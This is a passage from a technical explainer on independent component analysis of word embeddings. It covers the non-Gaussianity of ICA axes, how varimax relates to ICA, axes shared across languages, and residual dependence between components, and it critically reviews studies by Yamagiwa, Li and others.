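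| Log-cosh | (average of $\log\cosh y$, minus 0.3746)² | 0.0089 | 0.0011 and 0.0054 |
| Gaussian function | (average of $-e^{-y^2/2}$, plus 0.7071)² | 0.0211 | 0.0023 and 0.0154 |

All four measures are zero for a Gaussian variable. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed them for every ICA and PCA axis of the text8 vectors, with the raw coordinates and a Gaussian random variable as baselines. The ICA axes were far more non-Gaussian than the PCA axes. Nearly all the kurtosis values were zero or positive, so the departures from a Gaussian were mostly toward heavier tails.

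FastICA maximized the log-cosh measure, so ICA's lead on that measure was expected. The skewness result is more informative because log-cosh does not favor one-sided axes, yet FastICA found them, as it did on Musil and Mareček's news vectors.

The PCA and ICA axes also differ in how they relate to word frequency. Mu and Viswanath pointed out in 2018 that the top few principal components of word embeddings encode frequency. Yamagiwa and colleagues colored the words in their plots by frequency and saw this pattern on the top PCA axes, but no pronounced frequency bias on the ICA axes. This evidence is visual and covers eight axes per method. The rotation from PCA to ICA removes no information, so any linear formula that predicts frequency from the PCA scores has an equally accurate counterpart for the ICA scores. The frequency information is presumably spread over many ICA components.

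### How close together the top words lie

To compare the axes without human judges, Yamagiwa and colleagues used DistRatio, a score that Sun and colleagues had proposed in 2016. It replaces the judge in the word intruder test with distances between vectors. For each axis $a$, they took the top $k = 5$ words and a random intruder. The intruder had to be in the lower half of the ranking on axis $a$ and in the top 10 percent on some other axis. In their example, the top words are *windows*, *microsoft*, *linux*, *unix* and *os*, and the intruder is *hamster*. The average distance between two top words is

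$$\text{IntraDist}(a) = \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert}{k(k-1)},$$

and the average distance from a top word to the intruder is

$$\text{InterDist}(a) = \sum_{i} \frac{\lVert y_i - y_{\text{intruder}}\rVert}{k},$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the top words. DistRatio divides the distance to the intruder by the distance among the top words and averages over all $d$ axes:

$$\text{DistRatio} = \frac1d \sum_{a=1}^{d} \frac{\text{InterDist}(a)}{\text{IntraDist}(a)} .$$

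A ratio near 1 means that the intruder is about as close to the top words as they are to each other.

They compared four whitened versions of the same vectors. One used ZCA whitening, which keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the original coordinates. Another used varimax, a rotation that psychologists developed to make factor analysis results easier to read. All four versions are rotations of one another, so the distance between any two words is the same in each. The scores differ only because the axes have different top words and intruders.

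To give a sense of scale, the last column of the table lists the typical cosine similarity among the top words that corresponds to each ratio $r$. This value is $1 - 1/r^2$ if all vectors have length 1 and the intruder has a cosine similarity of 0 with the top words.

| Axes | DistRatio | Implied cosine similarity of the top words |
|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.37 |
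| ICA | 1.57 | 0.59 |

By this measure, words at the top of an ICA axis are much closer to each other than words at the top of any other kind of axis. The ZCA result suggests that the original coordinates have almost no meaning of their own, even after whitening.

However, DistRatio partly measures the length of the spikes. Two vectors of length 1 that both score $c$ on an axis, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine similarity of $c^2$. Five words with scores of 0.77 would produce a ratio of about 1.57 against an unrelated intruder, even if they had nothing else in common. DistRatio shows that the top words are neighbors in the embedding, but not that neighbors have similar meanings. Musil and Mareček's human judges provide evidence of similar meanings for ICA axes, although on different vectors.

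The result also depends on how long FastICA runs. DistRatio was 1.42 after 100 iterations, 1.47 after 200 (scikit-learn's default limit), 1.52 after 1,000 and 1.55 after 10,000. The figure of 1.57 comes from the same settings as the 10,000-iteration run, so the difference is probably due to the random choice of intruders. Yamagiwa and colleagues call the effect of the number of iterations very small, which is fair for the analogy and similarity tests but less so for DistRatio, where stopping after 100 iterations would have removed almost half of ICA's lead over varimax.

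### Keeping only the largest components

If a few axes carry most of a word's meaning, removing the rest should do little harm. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by keeping the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values in each word's vector and setting the others to zero, so the axes they kept could differ from word to word.

They then ran two kinds of test. An analogy question gives three words, such as *Athens*, *Greece* and *Baghdad*, and asks for the word that relates to the third as the second relates to the first. The program computes

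$$\text{Baghdad} + \text{Greece} - \text{Athens}$$

from the vectors and counts the answer as correct if *Iraq* is among the ten words with the highest cosine similarity to the result. The Google analogy dataset has 14 types of relation, and "capital-common-countries" is the type in this example. The similarity tests use six collections of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities of the vectors.

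| Test | $k$ | ZCA | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-common-countries | 1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| | 10 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| | 100 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| | 300 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average of 14 analogy types | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| | 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
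| Average of 6 similarity tests | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| | 100 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| | 300 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The four methods must score the same at $k = 300$, because nothing has been deleted and the methods differ only by a rotation, which leaves cosine similarities unchanged. This is also true for the analogy questions, because rotating the vectors of the three given words rotates their combination in the same way.

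Deleting scores breaks this equality. If a vector of length 1 lies along one axis, keeping only its largest score loses nothing. After a 45-degree rotation, the same vector has two scores of 0.71, and keeping only one loses half of its squared length. ICA's lead at small $k$ thus means its axes concentrate the useful part of a word's vector in fewer scores.

Even a score as high as 0.57 at $k = 1$, where each word has only one nonzero score left, does not require an axis for the relation between a capital and its country. It is enough that *Baghdad* and *Iraq* have their largest score on the same axis, while *Athens* and *Greece* largely cancel on another. At $k = 1$, all words whose largest score has the same sign and lies on the same axis have exactly the same cosine similarity to the result. With tens of thousands of words and 300 axes, more than ten words can easily tie, so the accuracy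 depends partly on how the program orders tied words. The results at $k = 10$ are more reliable evidence.

Even there, the benefit depends on the kind of relation, and a few axes capture what a word is about better than its grammatical form. With ten components, ICA scores 0.90 on matching countries with nationality adjectives, against 0.99 with all 300, and 0.74 on capitals of the world, against 0.92. It does much worse on past tenses (0.17 against 0.40) and on turning adjectives into adverbs (0.02 against 0.13). On average, ten ICA components retain about two-thirds of the full analogy score and four-fifths of the similarity score.

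ICA does not do best on every task. On matching countries with currencies, varimax scores 0.29 at $k = 1$ and 0.30 at $k = 10$, against 0.20 and 0.28 for ICA. Both methods' scores at $k = 10$ exceed the 0.23 that all four methods get with all 300 components, so deleting small component scores can occasionally help.

Whitening itself lowered the scores. When Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the tests on vectors that they had centered and rotated but not whitened, the average analogy score with all 300 components rose from 0.54 to 0.62 and the similarity score from 0.45 to 0.48. At $k = 10$, applying ICA's rotation to the unwhitened principal components gave 0.41 on analogies, compared with 0.29 for the best of four factor-analysis rotations, 0.19 for PCA and 0.13 for the original coordinates. This unwhitened version works better for someone who wants short word vectors. However, its columns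 are not meant to be independent, because ICA optimizes the rotation for whitened data.

### Varimax as a form of ICA

Varimax comes second on most of these tests. It is itself a form of ICA when applied to whitened data, which follows from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

The appendix treats varimax as a member of the Crawford–Ferguson family, a set of rotation methods that minimize

$$f_\kappa(Y) = (1-\kappa)\sum_i \sum_{j \neq l} y_{ij}^2\, y_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa \sum_j \sum_{i \neq m} y_{ij}^2\, y_{mj}^2$$

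over all rotations $Y = ZR$. The first sum is large when a word has large scores on several axes. The second is large when an axis has large scores for many words. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives a method called quartimax, $\kappa = 1/n$ gives varimax and $\kappa = 1$ gives factor parsimony.

Let $Q = \sum_i\sum_j y_{ij}^4$ be the sum of the fourth powers of all the scores. Squaring a row's total and taking away the fourth powers leaves the products in the first sum:

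$$\sum_i \sum_{j \neq l} y_{ij}^2\, y_{il}^2 = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j y_{ij}^2\Big)^2 - Q = \sum_i \lVert z_i\rVert^4 - Q .$$

The last step holds because a rotation preserves the length of every row. The columns work the same way. Whitening gives each column variance 1, so its squares add up to $n$, and

$$\sum_j \sum_{i \neq m} y_{ij}^2\, y_{mj}^2 = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i y_{ij}^2\Big)^2 - Q = dn^2 - Q .$$

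Putting the two together gives

$$f_\kappa(Y) = (1-\kappa)\sum_i \lVert z_i\rVert^4 + \kappa\, dn^2 - Q .$$

Only $Q$ depends on the rotation. Every method in the family therefore maximizes the sum of fourth powers, whatever the value of $\kappa$.

Yamagiwa and colleagues reach the weaker conclusion that the choice of $\kappa$ makes almost no difference because the second sum is nearly constant. If that sum were exactly constant, factor parsimony would have nothing to minimize. In their experiments, quartimax, varimax, factor parsimony and parsimax all had a DistRatio of 1.26 and the same average scores at every reported $k$, as the exact formula predicts. Bing, He and colleagues (2023) also note in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* that quartimax and varimax are equivalent on whitened principal components.

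The sum of fourth powers is kurtosis in another form. Each column has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of its fourth powers is its excess kurtosis plus 3, and

$$\frac{Q}{n} = \sum_j \text{kurt}(y_j) + 3d .$$

Varimax on whitened data thus maximizes the total excess kurtosis of the axes. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) states this result and compares varimax with FastICA, which maximizes the sum of the squared kurtoses when its contrast function is the fourth power. Squaring lets FastICA also find sources with lighter tails than a Gaussian. *Multiplicative Algorithm for Orthgonal Groups and Independent Component Analysis* explains that ICA can use the unsquared kurtosis, as varimax does, if all the sources are known to have positive kurtosis.

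It is easy to check that this recovers the sources when the ICA model holds. Suppose that the data come from independent sources with positive excess kurtoses $K_j$, and that axis $a$ gives source $j$ the weight $r_{ja}$. By the rules for kurtosis, the total over all axes is

$$\sum_a \text{kurt}(y_a) = \sum_j K_j \sum_a r_{ja}^4 \;\le\; \sum_j K_j .$$

The inequality holds because the squared weights of each source add up to 1, and a number between 0 and 1 shrinks when squared. The two sides are equal only if every source lies entirely on one axis. In the two-source example, the total is 10.22 on the source axes and half of that after the 45-degree rotation.

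The link between ICA and factor analysis is older than these embeddings. *Independent component analysis as a rotation method* (Jennrich and Trendafilov, 2005) applied ICA to a classic problem in factor analysis. Rohe and Zeng used the link to show that varimax can estimate the factors if they are independent and heavy-tailed. Their result answers a long-standing objection from statisticians that rotating the factors does not change how well they fit the data, so the data cannot favor one rotation over another. The objection holds for Gaussian factors, but by a theorem of Maxwell's, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation.

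Their examples closely resemble the ICA results on word vectors. In a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words in them, the principal components had "radial streaks" that varimax lined up with the axes. In a revised version of the paper, Rohe and Zeng (2022) applied varimax to citations among 22,688 academic journals. The 20 factors, ten for citing journals and ten for cited ones, had a median skewness of 8.1 and corresponded to fields such as medicine, economics and dentistry. One-sided, nameable axes are therefore not unique to FastICA or to word embeddings.

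### Why ICA and varimax still differ

If the text8 vectors were an exact mixture of independent heavy-tailed sources, and both programs found the best rotation, varimax and ICA would find the same axes. The difference between their DistRatios (1.26 and 1.57) must come from the contrast function, the optimization, or both, rather than from only one method targeting independence.

The contrast function matters because kurtosis, as Hyvärinen and Oja warn, is very sensitive to outliers. In whitened data with 300 dimensions, the average squared length of a row is 300. Suppose a rare word has a single row with a squared length of 1,500, five times the average. An axis pointing straight at that row would give the word a score of about 38.7. The row would add $1{,}500^2/115{,}058 \approx 19.6$ to the axis's average fourth power, which is 3 for a Gaussian, but only 0.0003 to the average of $\log\cosh$.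 Varimax could therefore align an axis with a single odd word that would have little effect on FastICA. Text data contain such outliers. Rohe and Zeng dropped 12 of the 50 leading principal components of the newspaper data because each was concentrated on relatively few articles.

Bing and colleagues note that the varimax objective has various local solutions and that no existing algorithm for the full rotation is guaranteed to find the best one. They propose a variant that has such guarantees and finds the axes one at a time. FastICA's DistRatio rose between 100 and 10,000 iterations, which suggests that it can also stop short of the best rotation. Yamagiwa and colleagues varied the number of iterations for FastICA but not for varimax, so their varimax score could also be lower than the method allows. Software defaults may also affect the results, since R's varimax function first scales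 every row to length 1 unless the user turns this off. The calculation above does not cover that version.

Running FastICA on the same vectors with a fourth-power contrast would help separate these explanations. If the DistRatio were near 1.26, the contrast function would be the likely cause of the gap. If it were near 1.57, the likely cause would be the optimization.

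## Axes shared across languages

The axes for cars, Italian and Japanese in the text8 vectors all came from one English corpus, and an axis can reflect quirks of the corpus as well as meaning. One way to separate these influences is to run ICA on other languages and see whether the same axes appear. Yamagiwa and colleagues did this in 2023 with English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They used 300-dimensional fastText vectors, which Grave and colleagues had trained in 2018 on a separate corpus for each language.

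They kept 50,000 words for each language, starting with words from the MUSE bilingual dictionaries and filling the remaining places with the most frequent other words. They then ran ICA on each language separately, so the Spanish vectors did not influence the English axes.

### Matching axes by correlation

The order of ICA axes is arbitrary, so to find out which axes correspond across languages, Yamagiwa and colleagues used translation pairs from the training part of the MUSE dictionaries. For English and Spanish there were 11,965 pairs, which covered 4,991 English words and 10,154 Spanish words. For every English axis $a$ and Spanish axis $b$, they computed the correlation

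$$c_{ab} = \operatorname{corr}\big(s^{\text{EN}}_{ia},\; s^{\text{ES}}_{i'b}\big)$$

over all pairs of an English word $i$ and its translation $i'$. If words for vessels score high on both axes and most other words score near zero on both, the correlation is high.

With 300 axes in each language, there are 90,000 correlations. The matching is greedy. It pairs the two axes with the highest correlation, removes both from the list, and repeats until every axis has a partner. It does not always give the best overall result. Suppose English axis 1 correlates at 0.8 with Spanish axis 1 and 0.7 with Spanish axis 2, while English axis 2 correlates at 0.7 with Spanish axis 1 and 0.1 with Spanish axis 2. Greedy matching produces pairs with correlations of 0.8 and 0.1, although the other assignment would give 0.7 for both pairs.

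After matching each of the other six languages to English, Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the axes by their average correlation. The first five concerned first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. Among the first 100 axes of English and Spanish, matched axes had clearly positive correlations, and nearly all other pairs had correlations close to zero. In later work on the same vectors, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the word for *boat* in each language had its largest score on the axis for ships and the sea.

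Greedy matching pairs every axis with another, even if the axes are pure noise. With about 5,000 independent words, the highest of 90,000 chance correlations would be roughly 0.06. A control therefore has to be matched in the same way, and Yamagiwa and colleagues used PCA axes. The matched PCA axes had lower correlations than the matched ICA axes, and many unmatched pairs of PCA axes had correlations far from zero. The ICA axis for ships and the sea had no counterpart among the PCA axes.

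The control rules out the matching procedure as the source of the ICA result. It doesn't show that the languages differ in the structure that PCA captures, because two languages can have almost the same covariance matrix and still have different PCA axes. This can happen when two components have nearly equal variances. Suppose that two principal components have variances of 1.00 and 0.99 in one language. If another language has the same variances along those directions but also a covariance of 0.005 between them, its principal axes are rotated by 22.5 degrees.

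The best-matched axis is also weaker evidence than it seems. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that first names such as *mike* are spelled the same in English and Spanish, so part of the match involves identical names rather than words with a common meaning. The heatmaps that show the shared pattern most clearly cover the 100 best-matched axes out of 300, with five words for each.

### Heavy tails in seven languages

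Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how far each language's ICA axes depart from a Gaussian distribution. Kurtosis was positive on every axis in every language.

| Language | Mean skewness | Median skewness | Mean excess kurtosis | Median excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.25 | 1.84 | 129.63 | 30.12 |
| Spanish | 2.50 | 1.84 | 54.43 | 24.18 |
| Russian | 2.49 | 1.75 | 48.65 | 22.63 |
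| Arabic | 2.06 | 1.50 | 57.03 | 23.58 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 1.01 | 35.70 | 20.08 |
| Chinese | 1.38 | 1.34 | 15.62 | 11.84 |
| Japanese | 2.13 | 1.88 | 58.38 | 21.31 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few axes have extreme kurtosis. A yes-or-no property that applied to about one word in 35 would have the English median kurtosis, and one that applied to about one in 17 would have the Chinese median. But their skewness would be 5.7 and 3.7 respectively, well above the medians in the table, so a typical axis is less one-sided than a yes-or-no property. English has the longest spikes, and Chinese and Hindi have the shortest. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open whether these differences come from the languages or from how the vectors were trained.

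Yamagiwa and colleagues also consider whether the spikes could be artifacts of the method. ICA is a kind of projection pursuit, a search through many directions for the one along which the data look most interesting, and such a search can find patterns in noise. If there are no more words than coordinates, some axis can give the words almost any list of scores, including a perfect spike. Citing Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), they say the risk is greatest when $d/n$, the number of coordinates divided by the number of words, is large. Here it is $300/50{,}000 = 0.006$, so they consider false spikes unlikely.

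A rough calculation supports them, though by a smaller margin than 0.006 suggests. In whitened Gaussian data, a typical row has squared length $d$. An axis pointing straight at that row gives it a score of $\sqrt d$, or about 17.3 here, and this one row raises the axis's kurtosis by

$$\frac{(\sqrt d)^4}{n} = \frac{d^2}{n} = \frac{90{,}000}{50{,}000} = 1.8 .$$

For kurtosis, the ratio to watch is therefore $d^2/n$, which is not small. Still, 1.8 is far below even the Chinese median of 11.84.

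The calculation assumes Gaussian noise, but outliers like those that can mislead varimax could produce a much higher kurtosis. Yamagiwa and colleagues' second argument addresses this problem better. Many of the axes recur in all seven languages, and chance patterns or isolated odd words would not be expected to line up across separately trained sets of vectors.

### Translating words with the matched axes

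If the axes correspond, a word and its translation should have similar scores, and it should be possible to translate a word by finding the nearest vector in the other language. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this from English into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian, with 1,500 English test words for each. They counted a translation as correct if the nearest of the 50,000 candidate words was an accepted translation, measuring nearness by cosine similarity with a correction for words that lie close to many others.

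They compared ICA and PCA with two supervised methods, which use translation pairs to learn a matrix $W$ that maps the English vectors $X$ to the foreign vectors $Y$. Least squares minimizes $\lVert XW - Y\rVert^2$ over all matrices. The Procrustes method does the same over orthogonal matrices only, so it can rotate the English vectors but not stretch them.

They then repeated the test after multiplying each language's vectors by its own random matrix $Q$. This distorts the vectors severely, because the two outer factors of $Q$, which they describe as roughly orthogonal, are square random matrices that stretch some directions nearly twofold and shrink others almost to nothing. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for the original fastText vectors and for MUSE vectors, which had already been aligned across languages.

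| Method | fastText, original | fastText, distorted | MUSE, original | MUSE, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.72 | 55.28 | 78.91 | 51.44 |
| Procrustes | 84.95 | 18.72 | 78.41 | 20.19 |
| ICA | 19.48 | 18.60 | 43.27 | 43.31 |
| PCA | 0.92 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 0.40 |

The distortion barely affects ICA because whitening undoes it. Let $Z = XA$ be the whitened version of the original vectors and $Z' = XQA'$ the whitened version of the distorted ones. Since $X = ZA^{-1}$,

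$$Z' = Z\,T, \qquad T = A^{-1} Q A' .$$

Both matrices are white, so

$$I = \frac{Z'^\top Z'}{n} = T^\top\, \frac{Z^\top Z}{n}\, T = T^\top T .$$

$T$ is therefore orthogonal, so the whitened distorted data are a rotation of the original whitened data. ICA searches through all rotations, so the best axes and the words' scores on them are the same as before, apart from order and sign.

The Procrustes method is not protected from the distortion. If $W$ was the right rotation before the distortion, the right matrix afterwards is $Q_1^{-1} W Q_2$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the random matrices of the two languages, and this is usually not a rotation. Least squares can still fit that matrix, but it loses accuracy because it now has to find the nearest word among distorted foreign vectors, whose cosine similarities have changed. PCA fails on both versions.

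Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that ICA "performed comparably to the supervised baselines". This holds only against Procrustes, and only on the distorted vectors. Their scores on the distorted fastText vectors are 18.60 and 18.72, and ICA is well ahead on the distorted MUSE vectors. On the original fastText vectors, Procrustes is right more than four times as often as ICA. Least squares beats ICA in all four columns.

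If both languages were whitened first, the algebra above would apply to Procrustes too, and its accuracy would be the same with and without the distortion. Matching ICA axes amounts to one particular rotation from the whitened English vectors to the whitened foreign ones. Procrustes finds the rotation with the lowest squared error on the training pairs, so its error on those pairs would be no higher than ICA's. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not test Procrustes with whitening.

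The appendix describes ICA's axis matching as supervised, because the correlations used to match the axes came from the same training pairs that the supervised methods used. ICA uses the pairs only to match axes, however, whereas Procrustes uses them to fit an entire rotation. Other methods need no pairs. In *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) aligned languages by comparing how similar words are to one another within each language, and performed as well as the best unsupervised methods of the time. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that future work could match ICA axes in a related way, by comparing the distributions of their scores.

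Many axes may match well despite ICA's low translation accuracy on the original vectors, because translation gives all 300 axes equal weight. If the scores have mean 0 and variance 1 over the translation pairs, the average inner product between a word and its translation is the sum of the 300 correlations between matched axes. Poorly matched axes add little to this sum, but their noise can bring a wrong word closer than the right one.

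The high Procrustes score also makes the shared axes less surprising, because it shows that the vectors of one language are close to a rotated copy of those of another. If the copy were exact, ICA would find the same axes in both. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers knew of this similarity before 2023, and present their contribution as showing that the common shape has spikes, many of which people can name.

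ICA does better on the MUSE vectors, perhaps because of the vectors themselves. Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute the difference to the vectors having been aligned in advance, but the random matrices destroy that alignment and ICA's accuracy stays at 43 percent, so alignment cannot be the reason. On the fastText vectors, ICA's accuracy for Spanish fell from 27.20 to 22.73 percent after the distortion, though in theory it should not have changed. FastICA probably found somewhat different axes the second time, so it is unclear how many would reappear in another run.

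### Which axes come back in a rerun

Li and colleagues studied this question in 2024 with the English, Japanese and Chinese vectors from the same fastText collection. They again used 50,000 words per language, including 6,903 dictionary words common to all three. They used Icasso, a procedure that Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito had published in 2004 for brain imaging.

Icasso runs ICA several times and checks which components recur. Li and colleagues ran ICA ten times for each language, which gave 3,000 components per language. The similarity $\sigma_{ij}$ of two components is the absolute value of their correlation. Icasso starts with each component in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Li and colleagues stopped merging at 300 clusters. Ideally, each cluster would contain the same component from all ten runs.

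A quality index measures how close a cluster $C$ comes to this ideal:

$$I_q(C) = \frac{1}{|C|^2}\sum_{i,j\in C}\sigma_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|\,|\bar C|}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in \bar C}\sigma_{ij},$$

where $\bar C$ contains all components outside the cluster. The first term is the average similarity inside the cluster, and the second is the average similarity to everything else. Ten identical components that are uncorrelated with all others score 1. If the ten correlate at 0.6 with one another and at 0.05 with the rest, the first term is $(10 + 90 \times 0.6)/100 = 0.64$ and the index is 0.59. A cluster with only one component would also score close to 1, because a component is perfectly similar to itself, so the size of a cluster matters as well as its index.

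The index dropped sharply below 0.8, which Li and colleagues used as their threshold. In English, 118 of the 300 clusters exceeded it, compared with 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. By this standard, 21 to 39 percent of the axes are reproducible. A single run of ICA on these vectors therefore returns many axes that another run would not closely reproduce.

Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese has more stable clusters than Japanese because each Chinese word in the dictionary corresponds to more English words. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since they ran ICA on each language separately and the shared dictionary words made up only 14 percent of the vocabulary. Heavy tails don't explain the difference either, because the median kurtosis in the seven-language study was much lower in Chinese than in Japanese.

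### Matches among English, Japanese and Chinese

To compare the languages, Li and colleagues took the central component from each of the 118 clusters with the highest quality index in each language. Only 64 Japanese and 104 Chinese clusters had passed the threshold, so 54 of the Japanese components and 14 of the Chinese ones came from clusters below it.

They then replaced greedy matching with a significance test that Hyvärinen and Ramkumar developed in 2013 to find brain activity patterns common to several people. For each pair of components from different languages, the test calculates how likely a correlation that high would be if the two were independent. It corrects for the large number of comparisons and leaves a component unmatched if it has no significant partner.

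The test found 47 groups of matching components:

| Languages in the group | Groups | Components |
|---|---|---|
| English, Japanese and Chinese | 26 | 78 |
| Japanese and Chinese | 10 | 20 |
| English and Japanese | 7 | 14 |
| English and Chinese | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 47 | 120 |

The matched components make up 34 percent of the 354 that entered the test. Li and colleagues give the figure as about 30 percent. 飯森, 松田 and 谷中 (2025) explain that figure as 47 out of at most 118 axes in the Japanese version of the study, *埋め込み表現の独立成分の言語内・言語間一貫性の分析*, but 47 out of 118 is 40 percent.

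Several groups have an obvious theme. In one, the top English words are *boat*, *sail* and *buoy*, while the top Japanese words mean "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling" and the top Chinese words mean "fisherman", "sampan" and "whaling". A second study therefore also finds an axis for ships and the sea, although its Japanese and Chinese words are more about fishing. Other groups concern religion, film, mathematics, war and language itself.

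A statistically significant match between two axes can still be weak. A correlation of 0.147 was enough to establish a group, and 0.111 was enough to add another component to it. At 0.147, scores on one axis explain only about 2 percent of the variance in scores on the other. Many of the matches may be much stronger, but significance alone does not show that two axes have the same meaning.

The test may also have missed real matches. A stable English axis could match one of the 182 Japanese components that Li and colleagues left out. In addition, they describe the matrices of component scores as having 50,000 columns, one per word, although only 6,903 words were common to the three languages. If the correlations covered all 50,000 columns, the unrelated words would have reduced them to about 14 percent of their true size, so a correlation of 0.8 would have shrunk to 0.11, right at the lower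 threshold.

Li and colleagues also asked five people fluent in all three languages whether the top words of matched components belonged to the same category of meaning. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 and conclude that the axes agree fairly well with human judgment. But Fleiss' kappa measures how far the raters agree with each other, beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.702 - 0.531}{1 - 0.531} \approx 0.364 .$$

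Here 0.702 is the observed rate of agreement and 0.531 the rate expected by chance. Five people who rejected every match would agree perfectly.

The chance rate of 0.531 implies that the share of "yes" answers was about 0.62 or 0.38, since two random answers agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ when a share $q$ of all answers is "yes". The raters therefore rejected at least about 38% of the proposed matches, assuming that the questionnaire contained no deliberate mismatches.

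There is good evidence for a core of axes shared across languages, but not for near-universality across all 300. Yamagiwa and colleagues called the meanings of the axes "nearly universal" in 2023. Li and colleagues later found that, of the 118 most reproducible English axes, 26 (22 percent) had a significant counterpart in both Japanese and Chinese, and 37 had one in at least one of the two. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the greedy matching used by Yamagiwa and colleagues gives every axis a partner, while the test used by Li and colleagues may be too strict in some respects.

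### Common meanings or common subjects

The axes that recur across languages might do so more because people write about similar subjects than because languages organize meaning in similar ways. Even when each language has its own training corpus, any large collection of modern writing is likely to include plenty about countries, meals, films, religion and war.

Musil and Mareček found a gender component with Wikipedia but not with news, which suggests that changing the corpus can add or remove an axis within one language. Similar corpora could plausibly help create matching axes in different languages.

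Neither cross-language study separates the two explanations. One way to do so would be to train separate vectors on, for example, news and fiction in both English and Japanese. If English news shared more axes with Japanese news than with English fiction, subject matter would be the more likely cause. The explanations also overlap, because people everywhere write about food and family partly for the same reasons that they have words for them, so "universal" would describe the topics of human writing as much as the structure of language.

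### Tests on multilingual models

A multilingual model represents many languages in one vector space, so ICA can run on all of them together without matching axes afterwards. 北野, 西田 and colleagues (2025), in *独立成分分析による事前学習済み多言語モデルの層を横断した単語埋め込み表現の分析*, did this with M2M100, a transformer trained to translate between 100 languages. They fed it 1,024 sentences in each of five languages (English, French, German, Russian and Japanese) from a corpus of parallel translations. At each layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, they averaged the token vectors within each word, pooled the words of all five languages and ran FastICA on the result.

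They examined the five most skewed axes at each layer. Near the input, the top words on an axis had similar spellings. From about layer 7 of 12, the top words began to share a meaning across languages. For example, one axis had words for "new" and another had the names of months. At the last layer, the top axes grouped words from several languages with the same or similar meanings. Many of these were function words or other words with few synonyms, whereas the axes of the fastText vectors were topical.

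Parallel sentences keep the subject matter the same in all five languages, so this design cannot show whether shared axes require similar topics. M2M100 was also trained on translations, which directly favors similar representations for equivalent words. Five axes out of 1,024 per layer, judged by their top words, are a small sample.

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* looks instead at how a sentence differs from its translation. For each of 25 embedding models, Myntti and colleagues fitted 32 ICA components to English sentences and their translations into another language, then measured how much each pair differed on each component. In models that were good at finding translations, most of the difference was in a few components, so a sentence and its translation scored similarly on the others. On the largest of these components, the words at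 the extremes were often markers of language. For one model and the English–Finnish pairs, the words at one end included the Finnish for "translated into Finnish" and "Finnish translation".

Across the 25 models, the rank correlation between this concentration and the translation score ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 for the ten languages tested. Part of this correlation may arise because some of the models were built for English only and would be expected to do poorly on both measures. For Greek, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.22 when Myntti and colleagues paired each English sentence with a random Greek one, so the result depends on correct translations and not just on a general offset between languages.

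Myntti and colleagues also checked reproducibility with eight runs on each of four models. The component with the largest difference was stable in all ten languages for two of the models, in nine for the third, and in seven for the fourth. It was more stable than the fastText axes, but it is only one prominent component out of 32. In preliminary trials with much larger numbers of components, the peak disappeared or FastICA failed to converge, which they attribute to their small and uniform datasets.

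## Dependence that remains between components

Word embeddings are only roughly a linear mixture of independent sources, so some dependence remains between their ICA components. For example, words about food are often related to drink, so a word that scores high on a food axis is more likely than other words to score high on a drink axis.

### Measuring dependence after whitening

In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured this dependence in 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on text8. Ordinary correlation was no use to them, because whitening sets it to zero for every pair of axes. They used the squares of the scores instead:

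$$E(S_i^2 S_j^2) = \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^{n} S_{ti}^2\, S_{tj}^2 ,$$

where $t$ runs over the words. After whitening, the squared scores on each axis average 1. If components $i$ and $j$ are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, which is also 1. A value above 1 means that words with an extreme score on one axis tend to have an extreme score on the other. Oyama and colleagues call this quantity the higher-order correlation.

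Two components can have a value of exactly 1 and still be dependent. Squaring also discards signs, so a word that scores 5 on one axis and $-5$ on the other counts as much as a word that scores 5 on both.

| Top words of the two components | $E(S_i^2 S_j^2)$ |
|---|---|
| *dna* and *acid* | 2.323 |
| *blood* and *disorder* | 2.124 |
| *greek* and *goddess* | 1.997 |
| *rabbi* and *judah* | 1.975 |
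| *dishes* and *beer* | 1.927 |
| *dishes* and *statesman* | 0.990 |
| *cpu* and *population* | 0.982 |

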